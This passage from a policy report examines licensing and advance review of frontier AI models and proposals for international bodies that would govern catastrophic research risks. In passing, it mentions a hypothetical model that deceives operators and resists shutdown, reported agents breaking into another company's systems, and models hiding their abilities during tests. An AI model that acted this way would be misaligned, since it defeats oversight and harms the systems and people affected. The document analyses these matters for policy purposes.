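Developers decide whether to train or release an AI model unless the law requires a licence or imposes a ban. In December 2026, none of the AI laws in the European Union, California or New York required a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model.

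### The laws already passed

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the widest duties. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, which may be before training ends, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, so the Act is stronger than a pure disclosure law.

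California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Voluntary promises are therefore binding while they remain in the framework, but the company may change the framework if it publishes its reasons. The law also applies the term "catastrophic risk" to much smaller disasters than those this report considers, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

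New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition.

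California had nearly enacted a similar prohibition in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court, so even this bill did not create a licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous.

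### Federal bills and voluntary testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

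The bill falls short of licensing because it requires developers to have their models tested but not to pass. A company could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model deceives its operators and resists being shut down, and release the model the next day. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the demand for information, backed by such a penalty, would still amount to regulation in practice and would be certain to grow. The bill does anticipate further regulation, since the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. Its options for preventing superintelligence could include nationalisation.

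The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Like Senator Paul's bill on pathogen research, it will expire at the end of the current Congress unless it passes.

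Other proposals would give officials the power to stop a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The states would lose existing laws in exchange for a federal power that officials might never use. A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published a framework in October that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go furthest,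 by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

The federal government tests AI models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is important because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to provide detailed information about them, and someone who stole the model could remove the refusals.

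An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models for 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had said 90 days. Officials finished a framework for these voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. If the criteria are secret, outsiders can't judge how demanding the reviews are.

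The White House accord of 29 September added commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, but didn't say what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)). By mid-October the force had told AI companies to report incidents and was working to a 120-day timetable (Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026)). The timetable would end around mid-February 2027. A task force can coordinate agencies and put pressure on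 companies, but it can't create a licensing requirement without Congress.

### How a compute threshold works

Any such law must define which models it covers. Most use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill set the threshold at 10^26, ten times as high.

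Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and American thresholds. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, it is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both.

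Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 operations also costs about ten times as much as reaching the European threshold of 10^25. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 29 days and cost about $14 million. Reaching 10^26 would take 289 days and cost about $139 million. With ten times as many chips, it would take 29 days and cost the same. A start-up with decent funding could cross the European threshold, but the American one was meant for a handful of very rich companies.

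Counting training operations works well as a legal test because developers have to plan them and therefore know before training starts whether the law will apply. An auditor can check the figure against chip records and electricity bills, and nobody has to predict what the model will be able to do.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and it is becoming a worse one. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a disclosure that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made on X in December 2026. He said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training, so the company did not stay below that threshold by leaving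 them out.

Read literally, the American thresholds would miss most of the year's models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Under SB 53, a large developer must still publish a framework if even one of its models is above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more compute. But the duties attached to individual models, such as SB 53's release reports, do not apply to a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

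Compute thresholds for government review will become less reliable as training methods improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but the review requirement would eventually cover harmless models from universities and small companies.

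As a partial remedy, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, and lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and legislators decide whether to adopt them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the most rigid, because a new definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

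### Other ways of choosing which models to review

An alternative is to regulate dangerous abilities directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests that simulate much of a threat from beginning to end. For biological weapons, novices might attempt a series of practical steps with and without the model's help, and the testers would compare their success. Such tests come much closer to measuring what the public cares about than a count of training operations does. But nobody can run them until a model exists, so regulators can't use them to decide who needs permission to train one. Regulating abilities also gives developers a reason not to look very hard for them, since finding one would bring regulatory duties.

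Company size is easier to measure. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small firms the expense of complying. But revenue is a poor guide to which models could cause a catastrophe. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train an extremely capable model without selling anything.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a third measure, pretraining loss, in November 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first and usually largest stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model, however much compute was used to train it. Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

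Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and add a dangerous skill afterwards. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured its models on material from its own codebase, which other companies can't use. They also found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years, so the leading models might already have passed a limit that seemed distant in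 2025.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, instead of trying to classify models. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an auditor would check. The cap would help with capable models that fall below a training threshold, because researchers need computing power to discover the more efficient methods that make such models possible. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, but they think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster. An auditor would also have to decide what counts as capability research, and companies would have an incentive to label it as something else.

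### Before training or before release

A licence before release protects customers and the public from a finished product, but not from a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems. Thieves could also steal a model that its developer had decided never to sell.

Companies may keep their best models for months before releasing them. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model at the time. A licence required only for release would not yet have applied to any of them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the same limitation because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, although its testing duty could begin earlier.

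Internal use matters most if the model is doing AI research. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI openly aim to automate that work. Even if no customer ever used it, a model that helps design its successor could pass on a hidden fault, or speed up progress until the people supervising it can't keep up. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies tell the government about AI's role in building new models. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Amodei wants a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself, which would go further than requiring companies to report.

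A licence before training would come early enough, but the agency could examine only the developer's security, the test environment and the record of earlier models, not what the new model would be able to do. A more sensible system would work in stages, as drug trials do. The agency would approve the start of training based on the developer's precautions, require tests of partly trained versions, and require fresh approval before the developer used the model for AI research. No law or bill described here creates such a system, and it would need far more staff and expertise than reading safety reports does.

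### Objections to advance review

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest developers, because a company that spends more than $100 million on one training run can afford a serious set of tests. Delay is a bigger problem for them, since the leading companies are only months apart, but none of them loses its position if all of them have to wait. The public, however, gets useful models later. Smaller companies would find the tests much harder to afford, and a threshold that exempts them also exempts any dangerous models they build.

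Critics also fear capture, in which regulated companies end up controlling their regulator. OpenAI was the market leader when Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, and a licence requirement might have kept out competitors. An agency would also need to hire from the companies it supervised. Exempting small developers would help only until one of them tried to build a frontier model. Published criteria and government-employed testers would be better protection, and the secrecy around the August framework is a bad start. For now, though, the alternative to government review is that the companies approve their own models.

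Even people who want to slow down disagree about China. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer methods to steal. Their argument is plausible while China is behind, but it can't justify an indefinite delay. Lifland accepts this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), arguing that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably need an agreement with China.

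The hardest objection is that the tests may not be good enough to support a licence. Developers have often justified a release by showing that a model failed at tasks a dangerous model could do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that this argument is getting harder to make as models succeed at nearly every task testers can set. A model may also hide what it can do, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists this among the behaviours to test for. Supporters of licensing can answer that the developer should bear the burden of proof, so a model nobody can assess should not be released. But if no test could ever satisfy the agency, the licence requirement would amount to a ban, and legislators should treat it as a ban when they vote.

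## Proposals for one body or treaty covering all dangerous research

A review board for pathogens and a licensing agency for AI would both have to find experts with no stake in the outcome and weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. Since the 1960s, a few scientists and lawyers have proposed a single institution to do this for any field that needs it. Their proposals range from a body that would only settle disputed facts to one that could forbid research anywhere in the world.

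### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, made the first of these proposals in 1967. Governments often face decisions that are partly scientific and partly political, and he thought they took advice on both parts from scientists who had already chosen a side. He proposed a separate institution that would judge the scientific part and publish its conclusions, with different people acting as advocates and judges.

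A task force advising President Ford worked out a procedure in 1976. Each side in a dispute would have an advocate, who would list the factual claims that mattered to the decision. The opposing advocate would accept or challenge each claim. The court would publish the accepted claims and hold a hearing on the others, where the advocates could cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome. They would report what they believed to be true and how certain it was, but would not recommend a policy.

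This would have suited the collider dispute fairly well. Physicists with no ties to CERN could have questioned Giddings and Mangano about their assumptions, without deciding whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

The task force wanted to test the procedure on a real controversy first. The best-known attempt came in 1977, when Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line and feared it would harm their health. The farmers and the power companies could not agree on terms, and the companies built the line. The farmers also objected to losing the use of their land, and a finding about health could not have settled that objection.

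No government ever established a permanent science court. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values cleanly, since choosing which facts to put before the judges is partly a political decision. They also feared that the public would treat a panel's provisional opinion as final. The Minnesota case suggests a more practical problem. A voluntary court needs both sides to take part, and a party that benefits from doubt or expects to win by other means has little reason to.

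### Posner's court, board and international bodies

Posner revived the idea in *Catastrophe* and added institutions that could stop dangerous projects. He proposed a science court for risky government projects, which would have included the Brookhaven collider. A federal board would review research in specified fields, such as high-energy physics, and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. He wanted stronger international authority mainly for bioterrorism and climate change, where one country's carelessness can hurt all the others. According to Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, Posner offered these measures as hypotheticals for discussion, not for immediate action.

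Posner's detailed analysis hardly covered AI or nanotechnology, two of the three fields in this report. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, notes that Posner set aside self-copying nanomachines and hostile superintelligent machines because they seemed to need decades of further science. Posner concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and tried to assess all four with the same cost-benefit analysis.

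Parson, a professor at the University of Michigan, agreed that all four risks deserved more attention but found that the common method failed as soon as Posner applied it, because the remedies were too different. Dealing with asteroids mostly means spending money on telescopes and deflection methods. A government can stop a collider fairly easily, because the machine is huge and publicly funded. The skills needed for a biological weapon are cheap to acquire, widespread and closely tied to useful medicine, so Parson thought controlling the knowledge was close to impossible. That left restricting scientists and the public, through a process that would have to be partly secret but still trusted. He was "deeply skeptical about who to trust" with such decisions.

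By this reasoning, Posner's board would work best on research that is expensive, conspicuous and dependent on the government. Training a frontier AI model is now expensive and conspicuous but does not depend on the government, so the board would need legal power over private companies.

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies risk, was suspicious of the science court for a different reason. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology), he suggested that a cynic would expect scientists to like such courts, where they would judge their own disputes by the methods they knew best, and to be less keen on precautionary rules, which reduce that advantage. Kantrowitz's use of judges from neighbouring fields only partly answers this, because a chemist with no stake in a physics experiment may still dislike the idea of outsiders stopping experiments.

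Stone also questioned whether officials would follow the analysis they were given. He cited a study of American water policy, which found that the authorities ignored economists and adopted grossly inefficient schemes because they saw themselves as crusaders for ample and pure water. A board whose purpose was to save humanity might be at least as prone to this.

### Wilson's treaty

Wilson found no existing treaty adequate to make a country prevent the escape of a dangerous engineered microbe. The Convention on Biological Diversity requires its members to "regulate, manage or control" the risks of using modified organisms, which he reads as including organisms inside a laboratory. But it doesn't specify measures such as staff training or building inspections, and has no means of enforcement.

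The Cartagena Protocol, which expands on that convention, mostly concerns organisms that cross borders in trade. If a modified virus escaped, the country responsible would have to notify any others that might be affected, which is useful but happens only after the escape. Members must also assess risks, but each decides for itself which ones are acceptable. That may be tolerable for modified maize, on which Europe and America have long disagreed, but it makes little sense for a virus that could spread from the member with the loosest rules to all the rest. A supplementary agreement on liability, in force since 2018, requires preventive action only where damage is significantly likely, so, like the American injunction test, it does not cover a disaster that is improbable but intolerable. The United States belongs to neither the convention nor the protocol.

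The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It allows researchers to make bird flu more contagious to prepare for a pandemic, because that purpose is peaceful. Members have urged one another to improve laboratory safety, but only in non-binding statements. They spent seven years negotiating a system of inspections, until the Bush administration withdrew from the talks in 2001, arguing that inspections would be ineffective and would harm biodefence research and the biotechnology industry.

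Wilson considered AI and nanotechnology essentially unregulated by international law. That is no longer quite true of AI, since the Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024. But the convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use.

Wilson proposes a single treaty for all three fields, with room to add others. It rests on the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty should not prevent action against a serious danger. Existing agreements apply this principle more or less strongly. The 1992 UN climate convention says only that uncertainty is no excuse for delay. World Trade Organization rules let a country restrict some imports when the evidence about a health risk is insufficient. The treaty on trade in endangered species goes further and tells members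 to act in the best interest of the species when in doubt. Wilson wants a rule this strong because weaker ones would let each country choose its own level of protection.

One of his examples is a swarm of tiny robots that would search for oil underground. A body of experts would first assess whether the available data gave reasonable grounds for concern that the risk exceeded an acceptable level. If so, every member country would have to restrict or ban the robots, and the developer would have to rebut the concern before continuing. If no amount of research could reveal the probability of harm, the experts could still order fairly cheap precautions against the worst case, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controlled weapons. They could also ban work until somebody proved that the damage would be limited. For example, a laboratory might have to wait for an effective vaccine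 before making a very deadly virus, although researchers usually need the virus to test the vaccine.

The experts would include scientists from each field, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public. Wilson compares their role to the EPA's and would let them require permits, write laboratory rules, prohibit technologies and punish violators even if nobody was harmed. Member countries could override them by a majority or two-thirds vote. The experts could also propose extending the treaty to a new technology, and a similar vote would bind every member, including those that voted against it.

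For this last power he cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members can tighten limits by a two-thirds vote. The protocol is a limited precedent because such a vote can only adjust limits on chemicals it already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries that accepted majority rule for a set list of chemicals might well refuse it for future technologies.

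Wilson also wants courts that would hear citizens' complaints about catastrophic risks. Each country could set up its own, or the treaty could create an international one. He calls the national versions science courts, but they would differ considerably from Kantrowitz's. The judges would preferably be lawyers with scientific training, and they would have to consider minority scientific opinions, even untestable ones. An international court could impose penalties and injunctions, and for some activities the developer would have to prove that the risk was acceptable. Such a court would have heard Wagner and Sancho, and it would have to hear anyone else with an untestable theory unless it required a conceivable mechanism, much as the German judges did.

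The remaining rules would apply to both publicly and privately funded scientists, which would close the largest gap in current American policy on pathogens. Dangerous laboratories would register internationally and open their records to inspectors. Each country would have to limit the number of these laboratories to what its regulators could supervise, and would pay for significant damage if it failed to regulate them properly. DNA synthesisers would need licences and electronic locators. Professional bodies similar to bar associations would require scientists to report colleagues who broke the rules. Scientists could still publish sensitive work after removing certain details, though this approach failed with the bird flu papers.

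This plan is much more complete than Posner's, but it says little about why governments would agree to it. Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, considered that problem and found no easy route to a treaty. Only a member country or certain UN bodies can put a treaty on the General Assembly's agenda. The World Health Organization has the wrong mandate for AI, and the United States has since left it. The UN's environment programme has experience with treaties, but engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside its remit. Wilson and Baum thought a new organisation might be best, though they admitted that many governments were tired of treaties. They wrote that an imminent threat or a catastrophe might change that.

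### Whether states already have a duty to act

A new treaty would matter less if international law already required governments to control these risks. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it does so for AI. Their premise is that the chance of AI causing human extinction is unknown but "not zero", and that the harm would be immense. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life in human rights law, it obliges states to regulate AI before the danger is certain.

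The premise is easy to accept but gives the argument little support, because almost any powerful technology also has a nonzero chance of causing catastrophe. The argument needs a minimum standard, such as a credible mechanism for catastrophe or serious concern among specialists, or it would require governments to regulate everything. AI would probably meet either standard.

The legal status of the precautionary principle is more doubtful. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to settle whether it was binding custom, and in 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea observed a trend towards making it so. Even if the principle is binding, its effect depends on which version applies. Druzin and colleagues take it to mean that preventive measures should not be postponed for lack of certainty. This is close to the climate convention's version, which Wilson rejected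 because it removes an excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action.

The argument from the right to life is stronger. The UN committee that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights said in 2018 that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. But the harm from climate change was already under way and the science was well established, so a court would have to go considerably further to treat extinction by AI as foreseeable.

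The argument is also hard to apply to the countries that matter most. China has signed the civil and political rights treaty but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but maintains that the treaty creates no duties to people outside US territory, who would make up most of the victims. A duty to take reasonable measures also lets governments choose the measures. California's disclosure law or a voluntary accord might be enough, and no international court could compel either country to do more without its consent. The argument is probably more useful as a tool for lawyers in countries whose courts already enforce human rights treaties than as a substitute for an agreement.

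### The case against a global authority

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Lerner (2018), a law professor at George Mason University, disputes the assumption that a global danger must have a global solution. He doubts that countries would agree, because they have different things to gain and lose. Some expect large military or commercial benefits from AI and nanotechnology and would not give up control of these technologies. He adds that the experiments are cheap enough for small groups to carry out unnoticed. That still fairly describes some biology, but no longer describes training frontier AI, which takes thousands of specialised chips.

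He also thinks a single institution would reason badly. People who work together tend to converge on the same opinion, and those who dissent rarely benefit from being proved right years later. American intelligence largely failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union, although a CIA analyst had set out the reasons in 1983. Separate groups are more likely to try different ideas. If ten independent teams each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

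This is a good argument for having many teams look for a vaccine or a way to control AI. But the same arithmetic counts against him when the teams are doing dangerous work. If ten laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of releasing a deadly virus, the chance that at least one will is also about 65 percent. Adding independent teams raises the chance of at least one success and of at least one disastrous failure, and research on pathogens or AI can lead to either.

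Lerner's third argument is that voters can remove a national government, but it is much less clear who could remove the officials of a global body, or whose votes would count. He regards the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that a politically accountable nation can act quickly. The example fits his argument poorly, because most members of Congress and most voters did not know about the project, and it created one of the dangers that led Albert Einstein to call for a world government.

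Finally, a global authority might itself become a catastrophe. It would need wide powers of investigation to find small, hidden experiments, and its officials might be so sure of their mission that they overrode anyone who disagreed. New technology could make such a regime very hard to overthrow, and people could not flee to a neighbouring country, as they can from a bad national government. Lerner warns against overstating this risk and asks only that people consider it along with the others.

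Wilson's treaty would not go as far as Lerner fears, since member countries would keep their armies and could overrule the experts. But a majority could ban a technology in a country that had voted to keep it, and one body would be responsible for rules, inspections and penalties. Lerner's objection applies most strongly to these features, and much less to a treaty that countries can leave and whose inspectors only report what they find.

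### What one body would gain and lose

A country could also set up a single body for all three fields without a treaty. The main attraction is independence, because if biologists, computer scientists and engineers sat together, most of the people judging an AI project would not depend on AI companies for their careers. The body could apply the same conflict-of-interest rules to everyone, and an applicant who argued that his field was special would have to explain why to people from other fields.

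One body could also track how small risks add up. Fischhoff points out that about one car trip in five million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in a hundred dies in traffic. A board may reasonably approve a single experiment with a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster. But if separate boards approve a thousand such experiments, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 percent, and no board has decided to accept that risk. A common body would also be responsible for projects that fall between fields, such as the use of AI to design a pathogen.

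A single body would have less expertise in each field than a specialized one. Someone who can judge whether a virus is likely to acquire resistance to a vaccine has no particular skill at telling whether an AI model is hiding its abilities. On a mixed panel, the other members would probably defer to the expert, who would often have the kind of stake in the research that the panel was meant to avoid. Inspections also differ by field. Inspectors of AI developers need records of chips and computing, inspectors of pathogen laboratories need to understand air filters and freezers, and molecular manufacturing still has nothing to inspect.

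It therefore makes more sense for specialist agencies to share procedures than to have one body make all the decisions. A common office could set rules on conflicts of interest, require dissenting opinions to be published and add up the risks, while the specialist agencies decided on particular projects. This would sacrifice some independence, but nobody would need to be an expert in everything.

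### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government appears to have proposed a treaty like Wilson's, and the most prominent recent diplomacy concerns AI alone. In 2023 Altman and two other founders of OpenAI suggested an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, expected several overlapping institutions to handle different parts of the problem, which has been the better forecast so far. At a UN session on AI in 2026, Guterres again called for a global system, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and a second session will follow in New York in May 2027.

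The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, has moved in nearly the opposite direction. Its *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina on 2 September, opens with AI's promise for productivity and growth. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that every member backed American-led principles favouring existing regulators and rules about demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical ones. A precautionary treaty would instead regulate harms that have not yet been demonstrated. China and Russia backed the principles too, but it is easier for countries to agree to do little than to agree on limits. In the same week, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), Chinese state-affiliated media accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology.

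Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to change the group's agenda. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that countries must agree on a core principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He hopes to turn this principle into an agreement called the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its proposed contents as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

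The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China both belong to it. But its declarations are not binding law, and requiring safety checks would not necessarily stop a developer whose model fails them. The checks may not be very informative either. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

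Burnham's order of priorities also carries a risk. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although members of parliament want stronger oversight at home. Common rules would spare British companies from obeying limits their rivals ignore. But if the talks fail or drag on, Britain could end 2027 with neither an agreement nor a law.

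## Whether the chance of catastrophe can be estimated

A judge deciding on an injunction, a review board reading a grant proposal and an agency licensing an AI model all have to assess how likely a disaster is, even if they never write down a number. The standard way to use such a number is to multiply it by the size of the harm, which gives the expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people has an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Under this test, a project is acceptable if its benefits exceed its expected loss and other costs combined.

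### Posner's calculation for the Brookhaven collider

Posner tried this method on RHIC, the Brookhaven collider, in *Catastrophe*. Parson reports that Posner valued the research at $250 million a year for ten years. After subtracting the collider's costs and slightly discounting later years, Posner got a net benefit of about $400 million.

He then estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, by doubling six billion deaths to allow for people who would never be born and valuing each life at $50,000. He put the chance of a strangelet disaster at one in ten million a year, which made the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years. Subtracting that from the gain of $400 million left a loss of $100 million, so by this calculation the collider should not run.

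Posner's result depends on the one in ten million chance of disaster a year, which was a guess. If the true chance is less than about one in 13 million a year, the same calculation comes out in the collider's favor. With the CERN team's upper limit of one in 500 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the result is clearly in its favor. Posner chose a figure between the upper limits published by the CERN and Brookhaven teams, so he treated those limits as if they were estimates.

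Posner's other figures are about as uncertain. For risks below one in a million, he cut the usual value of a life by a factor of a hundred, and Parson found none of his reasons persuasive. At $2 million a life, which Posner used for more likely disasters, even CERN's upper limit on the risk gives an expected loss of about $400 million, enough to cancel the net benefit. And if the research is worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider isn't worth building even if it is perfectly safe. Parson doubted that such calculations would ever decide anything, except when someone constructed them to justify a choice already made.

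Posner also inferred probabilities from government spending. According to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent one, which implies a probability of one in 500,000 a year. Posner thought the real chance was much higher and concluded that the country was spending too little. The reviewer objected that he had left out spending on intelligence, the military and ordinary medical research, and that including it would raise the implied probability to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The method also ignores whether more money would reduce the risk, and Parson points out that the right amount to spend on a risk that nothing can reduce is zero.

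### When the safety argument is wrong

Many physicists thought the probability of catastrophe was too small to be worth multiplying by the harm. The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman told The Harvard Crimson that the strangelet risk was "sufficiently close to zero that risk-benefit analysis is not helpful". Johnson reports that Mangano, at an Oxford conference, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one) for a black hole disaster at the LHC.

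Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. But arguments that look sound sometimes contain mistakes, and the chance of a mistake may be far larger than the risk in the report. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

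P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the report is right, and the second covers the case where it is wrong. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, there is one chance in a thousand of disaster. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

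The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

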